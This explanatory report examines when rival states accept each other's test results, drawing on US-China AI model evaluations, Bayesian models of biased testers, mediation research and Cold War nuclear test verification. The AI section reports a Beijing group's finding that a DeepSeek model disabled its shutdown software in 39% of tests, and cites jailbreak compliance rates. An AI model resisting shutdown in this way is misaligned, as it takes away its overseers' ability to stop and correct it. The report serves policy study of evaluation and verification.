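# When rivals accept each other's test results: shared evaluation bodies in arms control, science and AI

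## What it means to accept a rival's test result

Governments and companies regularly have to decide whether to act on test results that someone else produced. The decision is hardest when the tester is a rival. The United States and China now face this decision over artificial intelligence (AI). Testers in each country examine the other's AI models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT) and publish their findings.

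In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model drops its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Announcing the results, the US Commerce Secretary called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Five months later a team led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance tested 22 models, including American and Chinese ones, and ranked 18 of them for safety in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The Claude models of the American company Anthropic led,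 with DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT models level or close behind. Meta's Llama models looked robust until the testers tried jailbreaks, and then failed at least several times as often.

The American and Chinese teams tested different versions of DeepSeek's models on different tasks, so their reports do not strictly contradict each other. But if Washington asked Beijing to withdraw DeepSeek's models because of the American report, or Beijing asked Washington to withdraw Llama because of the Chinese one, the other government would probably refuse. According to Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the deadlock arises because Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider has checked.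 The two governments do talk. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported discussions about an incident alert system, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported discussions about testing practice. But comparing methods is still far from acting on each other's findings.

### What a test of an AI model consists of

An evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's performance. Testers also choose which prompts, tools and amount of computing to use to bring out the model's abilities, which they call elicitation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test for hacking ability. AISI says its narrow tasks check specific skills at four levels of difficulty, while its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks in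 which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on one such range of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete run is evidence mainly about small, weakly defended networks rather than a bank's.

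Other evaluations test how a model behaves when it has a choice. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes work by the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, a DeepSeek model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. A small change in the set-up can change a result a lot, so a reader who sees only the 39% learns little.

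### Three roles and four arrangements

Every case above involves a tester, who runs the test; a tested party, the state or firm whose object, site or model is tested; and a relying party, the state or firm that must decide whether to act on the result. One party can hold two of these roles, as when the US government tests DeepSeek's models to advise its own agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses only two roles, a Prover who tries to show compliance and a Verifier who judges it. This report treats the tester as a separate role because the arrangements below differ mainly in who does the testing.

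Under self-testing, the tested party runs the test and the relying party reads the report, but often no report is published. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day. The companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American firms.

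CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was testing by the rival. So was the Kimi K3 evaluation. Two governments carried it out together, but both are on the same side and no Chinese institution took part. A joint body is a testing organisation that the rivals staff or govern together. None of the AI reports described so far comes from one. Harack and colleagues propose something close to a joint body, a data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. It could run checks on sensitive data without revealing that data to either side.

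A third-party body belongs to none of the rivals. Fangcun says that it took no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so it looks like a third party to a Chinese customer choosing a model. An American official may group its report with other Chinese reports, because Fangcun is based in Beijing and its core members come from Tsinghua University. Whether a tester counts as a third party depends partly on who is relying on the result.

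### Acceptance, trust, belief and agreement

From here on, accepting a result means acting on it without repeating the test, whatever one thinks of the tester. Philosophers use a similar idea. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the classic account of acceptance as taking a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action, and distinguishes it from belief. Engel's *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (1998) also treats acceptance as a practical attitude that varies with context. The definition here is narrower because it concerns what a government or firm does, not what anyone in it thinks.

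Some invented cases help to keep acceptance apart from its neighbours. Take two rival states, Arden and Brume.

A country can accept a test result without trusting the tester. Suppose a laboratory in Brume announces that an AI model used in Arden's hospitals will give patient records to anyone who types a certain phrase. Arden's ministers regard the laboratory as a branch of Brume's intelligence service, but Arden switches the model off that evening without trying the phrase. It has accepted the result, though it trusts the laboratory no more than before. Arden may also fully trust an ally's laboratory but not accept its results, because a law requires a domestic laboratory to repeat every test.

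A country can believe a rival's test result without accepting it. Suppose Brume reports that the newest AI model from its rival, Arden, can plan a working attack on a power grid. Arden's engineers had already suspected this, and its ministers believe the report. They still leave the model on sale, because withdrawing it would concede that Brume has the right to judge Arden's products, and Brume's next report might be less honest.

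A state can also accept a warning it doubts. On a simple expected-loss view, acting on the warning makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, *L* is the loss from ignoring a correct warning, and *C* is the loss from heeding it. Suppose *L* is 100 and a month's delay means a loss of 5. A minister who gives the warning only a 20% chance of being right should still delay, because the expected loss from ignoring it is 20. The ministers who refused over the power grid could be using the same formula with a much larger *C* that includes the precedent heeding the warning would set.

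A state can accept a rival's test result and still reject the verdict, which is the conclusion drawn from the data, such as "violation" or "safe to release". Suppose Brume finds that one of Arden's models obeys 60% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, and declares it unsafe to release. Arden accepts the measurement without running its own test but rejects the verdict, and moves the model to a closed network inside one ministry, where it considers the risk tolerable. The two states can also agree on the verdict without Arden accepting Brume's result. If Arden withdraws the model because its own laboratory found the fault a week earlier, Brume's report changed nothing. A fair way to tell whether Arden accepted the result is to ask what it would have done if the report had never arrived.

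A rival may also accept a result for some uses but not others. It might consider a finding strong enough to justify warning hospitals but not imposing sanctions.

### From the object to the verdict

The 60% case works because a test result is a chain of steps. An inspector who suspects a factory of polluting a river starts with the river (the object), fills a bottle (the sample), runs the water through an instrument (the measurement) and writes down the readings (the data). She then works out how much the factory must have discharged (the interpretation) and concludes that it broke its permit (the verdict). The factory's owner can accept the readings but dispute the verdict, or say that the inspector filled the bottle downstream of somebody else's pipe.

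With an AI model, the object is a particular version with particular safeguards, and the sample is the set of tasks the testers choose. Two parties can agree on part of an evaluation and still reach different conclusions, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Yet CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test to rule out errors in its own set-up, so the two testers had the same data on that test.

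CAISI and DeepSeek differed mostly over the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. CAISI says it committed to its whole set of tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. That addresses the suspicion of selective testing, but DeepSeek still cannot rerun PortBench, so anyone in Beijing who uses the score has to rely on a test they cannot see.

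Interpretation comes next. CAISI turns the scores into a single scale with a model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits these values to the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and converts them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scores 800 and Opus 4.6 scores 999, so Opus has about three times the odds. CAISI gets the eight-month lag by comparing such scores with a trend line through successive American models. A critic could accept every score in the table and still ask why mathematics and hacking should count equally, since different weights would change the lag without changing the raw scores.

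Disputes can also start at the other links. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. This is sensible for comparing capability, but the object tested is then a version the public never gets, so the scores would be a poor guide to which product is safer to sell. On measurement, CAISI warns that its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to run below other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets.

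### Verification and its errors

Verification covers the same chain when there is an agreement to check. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a UNIDIR and VERTIC handbook for arms control officials, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying with an agreement. Monitoring is the part that obtains the information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI, where verification means determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. By these definitions, CAISI's work on DeepSeek is testing and not verification, because DeepSeek had made no promise to the United States that a test could check.

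States rarely depend on a single source. They also have satellites, sensors, intelligence and laboratories that they control alone, which arms control treaties call "national technical means". Harack and colleagues expect satellite images and intelligence to reveal the broad shape of a rival's computing infrastructure, which would make it harder to leave a site out of a declaration. They do not expect these sources to show reliably what the computers inside are doing. States can test some AI models on their own, but not others. DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters of V4 Pro, so CAISI could run the model on American cloud servers without asking anybody. A Chinese laboratory cannot do the same with Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its parameters.

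A party with some means of testing can check part of a report and rely on the rest. A state that reruns one test in twenty has still accepted the other nineteen. How much it wants to check will depend on how far it trusts the tester, and a contributor to a UNIDIR journal writes that more trust means less need for verification. Dong points out that Cold War arms control began before the rivals trusted each other, and he thinks work on AI safety can too.

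However much inspectors check, they will sometimes report a violation where there is none (a false alarm) or pass a party that is cheating (a missed violation). Suppose they visit 1,000 sites, of which 20 break the rules, with a test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. They will catch 18 violators and miss 2. They will also flag 49 of the 980 innocent sites, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, about a quarter, are real. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce the number of false alarms but let more violators through.

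Parties that rely on a test tend to fear missed violations, while the parties being tested tend to fear false alarms. A rival tester may benefit from a false alarm, which makes its alarms weaker evidence of a violation. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that imperfect verification can still deter, because a violator never knows whether it will be caught. They also warn that a violator may use the process to claim a "clean bill of health", which the two missed sites in the example would have.

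Before acting on a rival's result, then, a relying party has a good deal to ask:

- Does the tester stand to gain from one answer, and what is the report still worth if so?
- If we measure together, how can each of us know that the instruments and data are genuine?
- Can anyone test the object without learning the secrets inside it?
- Do the inspectors hand over data, or do they also pronounce the verdict?
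- Did scientists from our side help to write the findings, and does that make us any more willing to use them?
- What would show that a foreign laboratory's result is as good as one from our own?
- Does the test measure what it claims to measure, and would the object behave the same way outside the test?
- How much could the tester see, and who had the power to limit what the tester saw or published?

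## Bias: what a report is worth when the tester may favour one side

A tester is biased when it prefers one answer and may let that preference shape its report. How much this reduces the report's value depends on which answer the tester prefers and whether the report supports that answer. Suspected bias is usually not a good reason to ignore a report altogether, though governments often treat it as one.

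### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Write V for "there is a violation" and R for the report. The chance of a violation, once the report has arrived, is

P(V | R) = P(R | V) × P(V) / [P(R | V) × P(V) + P(R | not V) × P(not V)].

P(V), the "prior", is the chance of a violation before the report, and P(R | V) is the chance of getting this report if there is a violation. The chance of a violation given the report, P(V | R), is the share of violations among all the situations that would have produced the report.

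In this hypothetical example, a state puts the chance that a rival is breaking an agreement at 20%. As in the previous section, the test catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms in 5% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 involve a violation. An unbiased tester catches 180 of these and misses 20. Among the 800 innocent cases, it raises 40 false alarms and reports "clean" 760 times. Of its 780 "clean" reports, 20 are wrong, so the chance of a violation after a "clean" report is 2.6%. Of its 220 "violation" reports, 180 are right, or 82%.

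Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the tester always clears the tested party, whatever the data show. In 300 of the 1,000 cases it reports "clean" automatically, and 60 of those contain violations. In the other 700 it works honestly and misses 14 violations. A "clean" report is now wrong in 74 of 846 cases, or 8.7%, but a "violation" report is still right in 126 of 154, or 82%.

Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the tester always accuses. In 1,000 cases, it would then make 300 automatic accusations, 240 of them against innocent parties, and only 186 of its 454 "violation" reports would be correct.

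| Tester | Chance of a violation after "clean" | Chance of a violation after "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.6% | 82% |
| 30% chance of always clearing | 8.7% | 82% |
| 30% chance of always accusing | 2.6% | 41% |
| 15% chance of each | 6.3% | 51% |

Whether these differences matter depends on what the relying party has to decide. The minister in the previous section should delay whenever the chance of a violation is above 5%. An accusation from a possibly hostile tester leaves that chance at 41%, so the minister should still delay. Possible friendly bias would change the decision, because it raises the chance of a violation after a clean report from 2.6% to 8.7%, which is above the threshold.

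### Reports against interest

The 82% figure holds even if the tester may favour the side being tested, because a tester who always clears that side never reports a violation. Anyone who does report one must have looked at the data. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) makes a similar argument about foreign policy advisers, following a model that the political scientist Randall Calvert published in 1985. When an adviser who normally favours a policy recommends against it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

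The AI evaluations in the previous section include findings that favour the tester's rival. For example, Claude came first in the Beijing team's ranking, and DeepSeek beat Anthropic on a mathematics contest in CAISI's tests. A reader in Beijing who suspects CAISI of favouring American companies has no reason to discount the mathematics score for that reason.

One unwelcome finding does not justify giving the same credit to the rest of the report. It proves the tester honest in the example only because the example assumes that a biased tester never reports against its leaning. A cleverer tester might include a few unwelcome findings to make the others look honest. The reader also has to know which way the tester leans. A safety group in Beijing might favour Chinese companies or alarming results about everybody's models. When the reader cannot tell, both kinds of report are weaker evidence,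 as the last row of the table shows.

A reader can also learn about the tester from a run of reports. Suppose the tester with a 30% chance of always clearing has now cleared ten unrelated sites, each with a 20% prior chance of a violation. An honest tester would do that only about 8% of the time, so the chance that this one always clears rises to 84%. After an eleventh "clean" report, the chance of a violation at that site is still 18%, barely below the 20% prior. A single "violation" report in the run would have shown that the tester does not always clear, which would have restored the full value of its "clean" reports.

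An accusation can even backfire if the reader suspects that the accuser is hostile. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines rational models in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's good opinion. That cannot happen in the example here, because a hostile tester accuses guilty and innocent alike, so its accusations at worst leave the reader's estimate at 20%. The estimate would fall below 20% only if the tester accused the innocent more often than the guilty, as a company might if it attacked only competitors with good products.

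### A joint body that speaks only when its halves agree

Suppose the two suspect testers form one organisation. One has a 30% chance of always clearing, and the other has a 30% chance of always accusing. Otherwise, each reports what the data show. Both read the same data, and the organisation publishes a finding only if they agree.

If the data point to a violation, the half that may lean towards accusing will say "violation" whether or not it is honest, so agreement depends on the other half, which is honest 70% of the time. If the data look clean, agreement likewise depends on the half that may lean towards accusing. The halves can never agree on a finding that contradicts the data, because a "clean" finding against the data, for example, would need the signature of the half that has no wish to clear anyone. Agreed findings are therefore again as informative as an unbiased test, with the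 probability of a violation at 2.6% after "clean" and 82% after "violation".

The drawback is that the body reports on only 700 of the 1,000 cases. Of the 300 it says nothing about, 60 contain violations. That 20% rate equals the prior, so a reader learns nothing from the silence. Publishing the two halves' separate opinions would not help, since whenever they disagree the lenient half says "clean" and the severe half says "violation". Bias no longer corrupts what the body publishes, but a biased half can still gain by blocking a finding, and 54 of the 180 violations that the test catches go unreported this way. Real international bodies have run into deadlocks of this sort, as the section on inspectorates describes.

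Silence is uninformative only because both halves are equally likely to be biased. If the severe half had a 50% chance of always accusing, it would block "clean" findings more often than the lenient half blocks accusations, and silence would lower the estimated chance of a violation to 14%.

The result also holds only if the two halves of the staff keep leaning in opposite directions. If their governments strike a bargain to clear each other's sites, unanimity is worthless. The example treats bias as unrelated to guilt, but a party with something to hide has more reason to pressure its half of the staff. Suppose the lenient half is biased in 60% of guilty cases and 22.5% of innocent ones, which still averages 30%. The probability of guilt after an agreed "violation" then falls to 70%, because more true findings are blocked and false alarms make up a larger share of those that remain. The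 probability of guilt after silence rises to 32%, which makes silence mild evidence of guilt.

#### Shared errors and controlled samples

Two halves that read the same data have the same blind spots. If the instrument actually misses half of all violations, an agreed "clean" leaves a 12% chance of a violation, and neither half will notice. A careless reader may make this worse by counting the two signatures as two tests. If the instrument is as accurate as assumed, clean results from two independent tests would cut the chance of a violation to 0.3%, while one test read by both halves leaves it at 2.6%, about nine times as high.

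Common training can have a similar effect to a common instrument. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) consider a leader who can consult either a like-minded adviser whose information overlaps with the leader's own or a more biased adviser whose information is independent. The biased adviser may be the better choice. A government that relies only on its own half of a joint body could face the same problem of overlapping information if the staff of that half learned their methods in the same laboratories as its other advisers.

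The tested party may also control the sample. If a guilty party can always hand over clean material, the test performs the same whether the party is guilty or innocent. Every alarm is then a false alarm, and the reader's estimate of the probability of guilt stays at 20% whichever result is reported. If the trick works only half the time, a "clean" report lowers that estimate to 12%. Agreement between the two halves of a shared evaluation body doesn't protect against this, because both are honestly testing the wrong sample.

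Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove a related result about mediators who carry messages between two states. Each state has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, both to its rival and to any mediator the rival will believe. If the rival won't believe the mediator, the states may confide in it, but it cannot convincingly pass on what it learns. So a mediator whose only information comes from the two states can achieve nothing that they could not have achieved by talking directly, whatever its preferences or biases. The exception is a mediator with its own source of information, such as the American envoy Robert Gates, who in 1990 brought intelligence and war-game results to India and Pakistan about what they stood to lose in a war.

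The result applies only partly to testing, because a soil sample is harder to fake than a claim about resolve. It applies to the extent that the tested party chooses what the tester sees.

### Can a biased tester be more believable than a neutral one?

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that for some messages a mediator has to be biased to be believed, whereas the discussion so far has treated bias as harmless at best. He begins with two attempts to persuade a government to back down. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while other Russians were warning Slobodan Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic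 accepted NATO's terms. The warnings were similar, but Haig sympathised with Britain, whereas Russia was known to side with Serbia.

Galtieri understandably discounted Haig, but Kydd argues, surprisingly, that a mediator with no preference between the sides would have done no better. In his model, one state is content with the status quo but does not know whether its opponent would rather fight than accept it. The mediator has private information about this that is right more often than wrong. She speaks to the state, which cannot check what she says, and the state then makes an offer that the opponent either accepts or fights over. If the state believes its opponent is weak, it will offer less, which raises the risk of war.

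A mediator who only wants to prevent war has a reason to lie when her information suggests that the opponent is weak. With the values Kydd uses for his charts, his formulas give a 20% chance of war if she tells the truth and about 3% if she says the opponent is strong. She will therefore always say "they will fight", and the state, knowing this, will ignore her. A mediator who shares the state's interest in the disputed territory has a reason to admit when a small offer would do, so the state can believe her when she recommends a large one. With the same values, she tells the truth as long as she cares about the territory between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as the state does. Above that range, she would urge the state to hold out even against an opponent she thinks will fight.

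Kydd points out that this argument differs from Calvert's. Calvert asks which advice is informative when advisers have fixed tendencies and do not act strategically, whereas Kydd asks when a mediator who chooses what to say has a reason to be honest.

A tester can be neutral between two states and still care about the result. An inspector who wants an agreement to survive has a motive to report "clean", and a state may reasonably believe "clean" more readily from staff who share its fear of being cheated. But Kydd's mediator makes unsupported statements about another state's willingness to fight, while a tester can attach its readings. The less a relying party can check those readings, the more Kydd's problem applies. A fixed rule, such as publishing every result above an agreed threshold, would also help, because it removes the choice that tempts Kydd's mediator to lie.

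#### What later work did to the argument

The disagreement is partly about what "neutral" means. Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preference about the terms of a settlement. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, models impartial mediators who prefer terms somewhere between the two sides' positions. Such a mediator can have reason to tell the truth, and Rauchhaus concludes from his model and from historical disputes that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

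Kydd himself reached a different answer for a different task in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006). A mediator trying to persuade two parties that each can trust the other is ineffective if he leans to one side or cares only about cooperation. To succeed in a single encounter, he must care about the issue and hold a moderate position on it. Wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias, which should matter to a laboratory that expects to publish for decades.

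The historical evidence is mixed. Svensson's *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) summarises his studies of civil wars, which found that mediators who favoured the government were particularly good at bringing about settlements. His main explanation is that a government fears rebels will exploit a deal, and rebels can calm that fear by accepting a mediator from the government's side. This has little to do with truthful information. Beber's *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the mediators most likely to succeed tend not to volunteer, which would distort any simple comparison of success rates. Kydd's leading example is also open to dispute, since he cites a critic who thinks Russia had stopped backing Milosevic by then.

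How researchers sort the cases also matters. Rauchhaus reanalysed a database of disputes, regrouping its categories of mediation, and found that mediation aimed at addressing missing information is highly effective. Fey and Ramsay also regrouped the categories in that database, but found no significant effect where the mediator had no information of its own. Both findings can be true if the successes came from mediators with their own sources of information.

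The most relevant study for a joint body is Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024). She looked at teams of mediators in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 and found that those with a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only when the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings*, which covers civil war mediation from 1975 to 2004, similarly found that international organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed out. This is encouraging for a joint body made up of opposed halves, but all these studies count settlements, and a signed settlement does not show that anybody's report was accurate. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux say in *When Does Mediation Work?* that causal evidence is still limited even for settlements.

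*Biased Mediation* (Kim and Lee, 2024) models whether parties to a dispute would accept a biased mediator. In the model, parties with a lot of private information accept one as long as the bias is not too great, and the mediator can then promote peace as well as an unbiased one could.

### Bias, incompetence and money

People who distrust a tester often run three complaints together: that it takes sides, that it does poor work, and that somebody pays it.

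Poor work makes both kinds of report less reliable. An unbiased tester might catch only 60% of violations and raise false alarms in 20% of innocent cases. With the same 20% prior, the chance of a violation is 11% after a "clean" report and only 43% after a "violation" report. Because this tester favours neither side, neither report gains credibility from going against its interest. An organiser can expose the tester's poor work by sending it samples whose true values are known. A skilled but partisan tester would pass that check and then misreport the samples that matter.

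Competence and bias can also occur together. Haig's years of dealing with British officials made him a good judge of whether Britain would fight, but also made him sympathetic to them. Chinese testers may likewise know DeepSeek's models best and have the strongest ties to the company. The later version of *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader choosing between a friendly adviser who knows less and a biased one who knows more. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may at first do best to drop the friendly one, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. The leader replaces the better-informed adviser only when the bias is greater still.

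Funding is a reason to suspect bias, and the two can come apart. A laboratory that depends on the tested party's fees may report honestly to protect its name, while one that takes nothing may be fiercely patriotic. In the worked example, news about funding changes the chance that the tester always clears. If a reader puts that chance at 30% for a tester on the tested party's payroll and at 10% for one that takes no money, "clean" leaves an 8.7% chance of a violation in one case and 4.7% in the other. Fangcun's refusal of money from DeepSeek earns it a discount of this sort, but only with readers whose worry was money. (Who pays AI evaluators, and what the payers can ask for, comes up in the section on access.)

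The 30% in all these calculations is an assumption, and different readers will choose different figures. Svensson describes how Norway, while mediating in Sri Lanka, helped the Tamil Tigers build the organisation they needed for talks, and how many in the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as the rebels' ally. Even when a tester is fair, one government may put the chance that the tester's accusation is true at 82% and the other at 41%.

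## Joint measurement: when both rivals hold the instruments

Two governments that disagree about how likely an accusation is to be true can try to settle the question by taking the measurement together. The United States and the Soviet Union did so only after arguing for more than a decade over the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests. Both countries had good instruments, but they disagreed about a constant in a formula, and American scientists could not determine it without a Soviet explosion of known size.

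### The 150-kiloton dispute

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismology had little to do with the choice of limit. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer because the US defence secretary insisted on 150. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it from 1976.

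Explosions of this size are easy to detect. Seismic stations all over the world record them, and seismology had been part of test-ban diplomacy since a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1958. Estimating the yield is harder. Seismologists first work out a magnitude from the P waves, the compressional waves that arrive first:

m_b = log(A / T) + C

Here A is the largest amplitude in the first few seconds, T is the length of one wave cycle, and C corrects for distance. After averaging over many stations, they convert the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, using

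m_b = a + b log Y.

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. For American analysts, these were tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The constant a depends on the rock. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, absorbs less of it. A bomb in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger from a distance than the same bomb in Nevada. The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

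For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use log Y = 1.25 m_b − 4.95, which is the same as m_b = 3.96 + 0.80 log Y. (The US government kept its own constants classified.) To apply the formula to Semipalatinsk, an analyst first subtracts a "bias" from the magnitude. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the formula gives these yields:

| Bias subtracted | Where the value comes from | Estimated yield |
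|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula, uncorrected | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | about 270 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh | about 130 kilotons |

A difference of 0.1 in seismic magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. Two analysts could therefore agree on every seismogram but interpret them differently, and so disagree on whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

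Evernden and Marsh had two ways of estimating the bias from outside the Soviet Union. Surface waves mostly avoid the hot zone, so a yield calculated from them can be compared with the P-wave yield. P waves travel more slowly through hot rock, and Soviet bulletins had printed P-wave arrival times at Semipalatinsk for decades. Both methods gave a bias of about 0.45. But the surface-wave method assumes that the explosion did not release much stress already stored in the rock, an assumption some seismologists had doubted.

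### How a measurement error became an accusation

In 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction. To be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, it recommended about half the correction the data suggested, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

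The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* gives the accusers' version, that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that within a year the Soviet Union was again testing at about twice the limit. The largest tests at Semipalatinsk did grow in the late 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, mentions a possible innocent explanation, that the Soviet Union had moved its large tests there from the Arctic.

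The suspicion had some basis. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk since 1978. They thought the true bias might be slightly higher, or that the local rock had affected the magnitudes. Sykes and his colleagues, using their own station corrections, got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest. Both teams thought the Soviet Union was probably complying, but their averages differed by about 25 kilotons. Evidence from outside the country made regular testing at 300 kilotons very implausible, but it could not establish whether a test had been 150 kilotons or 175.

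Officials made the uncertainty sound worse than it was. American analysts described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would pass as legal about one time in five, and five such tests in a row would all pass only about once in 3,000, so a country could not plan on cheating undetected.

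That argument covers only random error. If a is wrong, every reading is wrong in the same direction, and recording another hundred tests does not reduce that error.

As a remedy, the treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area once it was ratified. But the Senate would not ratify it, partly because it doubted the measurements, so the data that would have improved them did not arrive until June 1988. Many experts also doubted the value of yields that the Soviet Union declared itself. The Americans needed to measure a Soviet explosion themselves, because if the Soviet Union had understated every yield by the same proportion, they would have calculated the wrong constant from consistent data.

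### The stations of 1986

Private scientists got to Kazakhstan before the US government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities set up the first of three stations near the test site on 9 July. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC said in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) that the group had strong Soviet support and hoped to show that such stations were possible.

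At first there were no nuclear explosions to record, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. The Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of known size instead. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a recording of one such explosion, which was equivalent to ten tons of TNT and took place 255 kilometres away. Its signal stands out clearly even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

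In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations of its own in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House refused, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. A Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), credits it with restarting stalled negotiations. The project may have helped, but the negotiations moved towards a different instrument.

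Much of this story comes from people who took part in it. Paine worked for the NRDC, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their article and that study are not independent sources. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is a more useful source because its findings went against its interest. It designed nuclear weapons and relied on testing them, yet its statistical studies found that the Soviet record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

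### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens. A bigger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so an analyst who knows the surrounding rock can work out the yield. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

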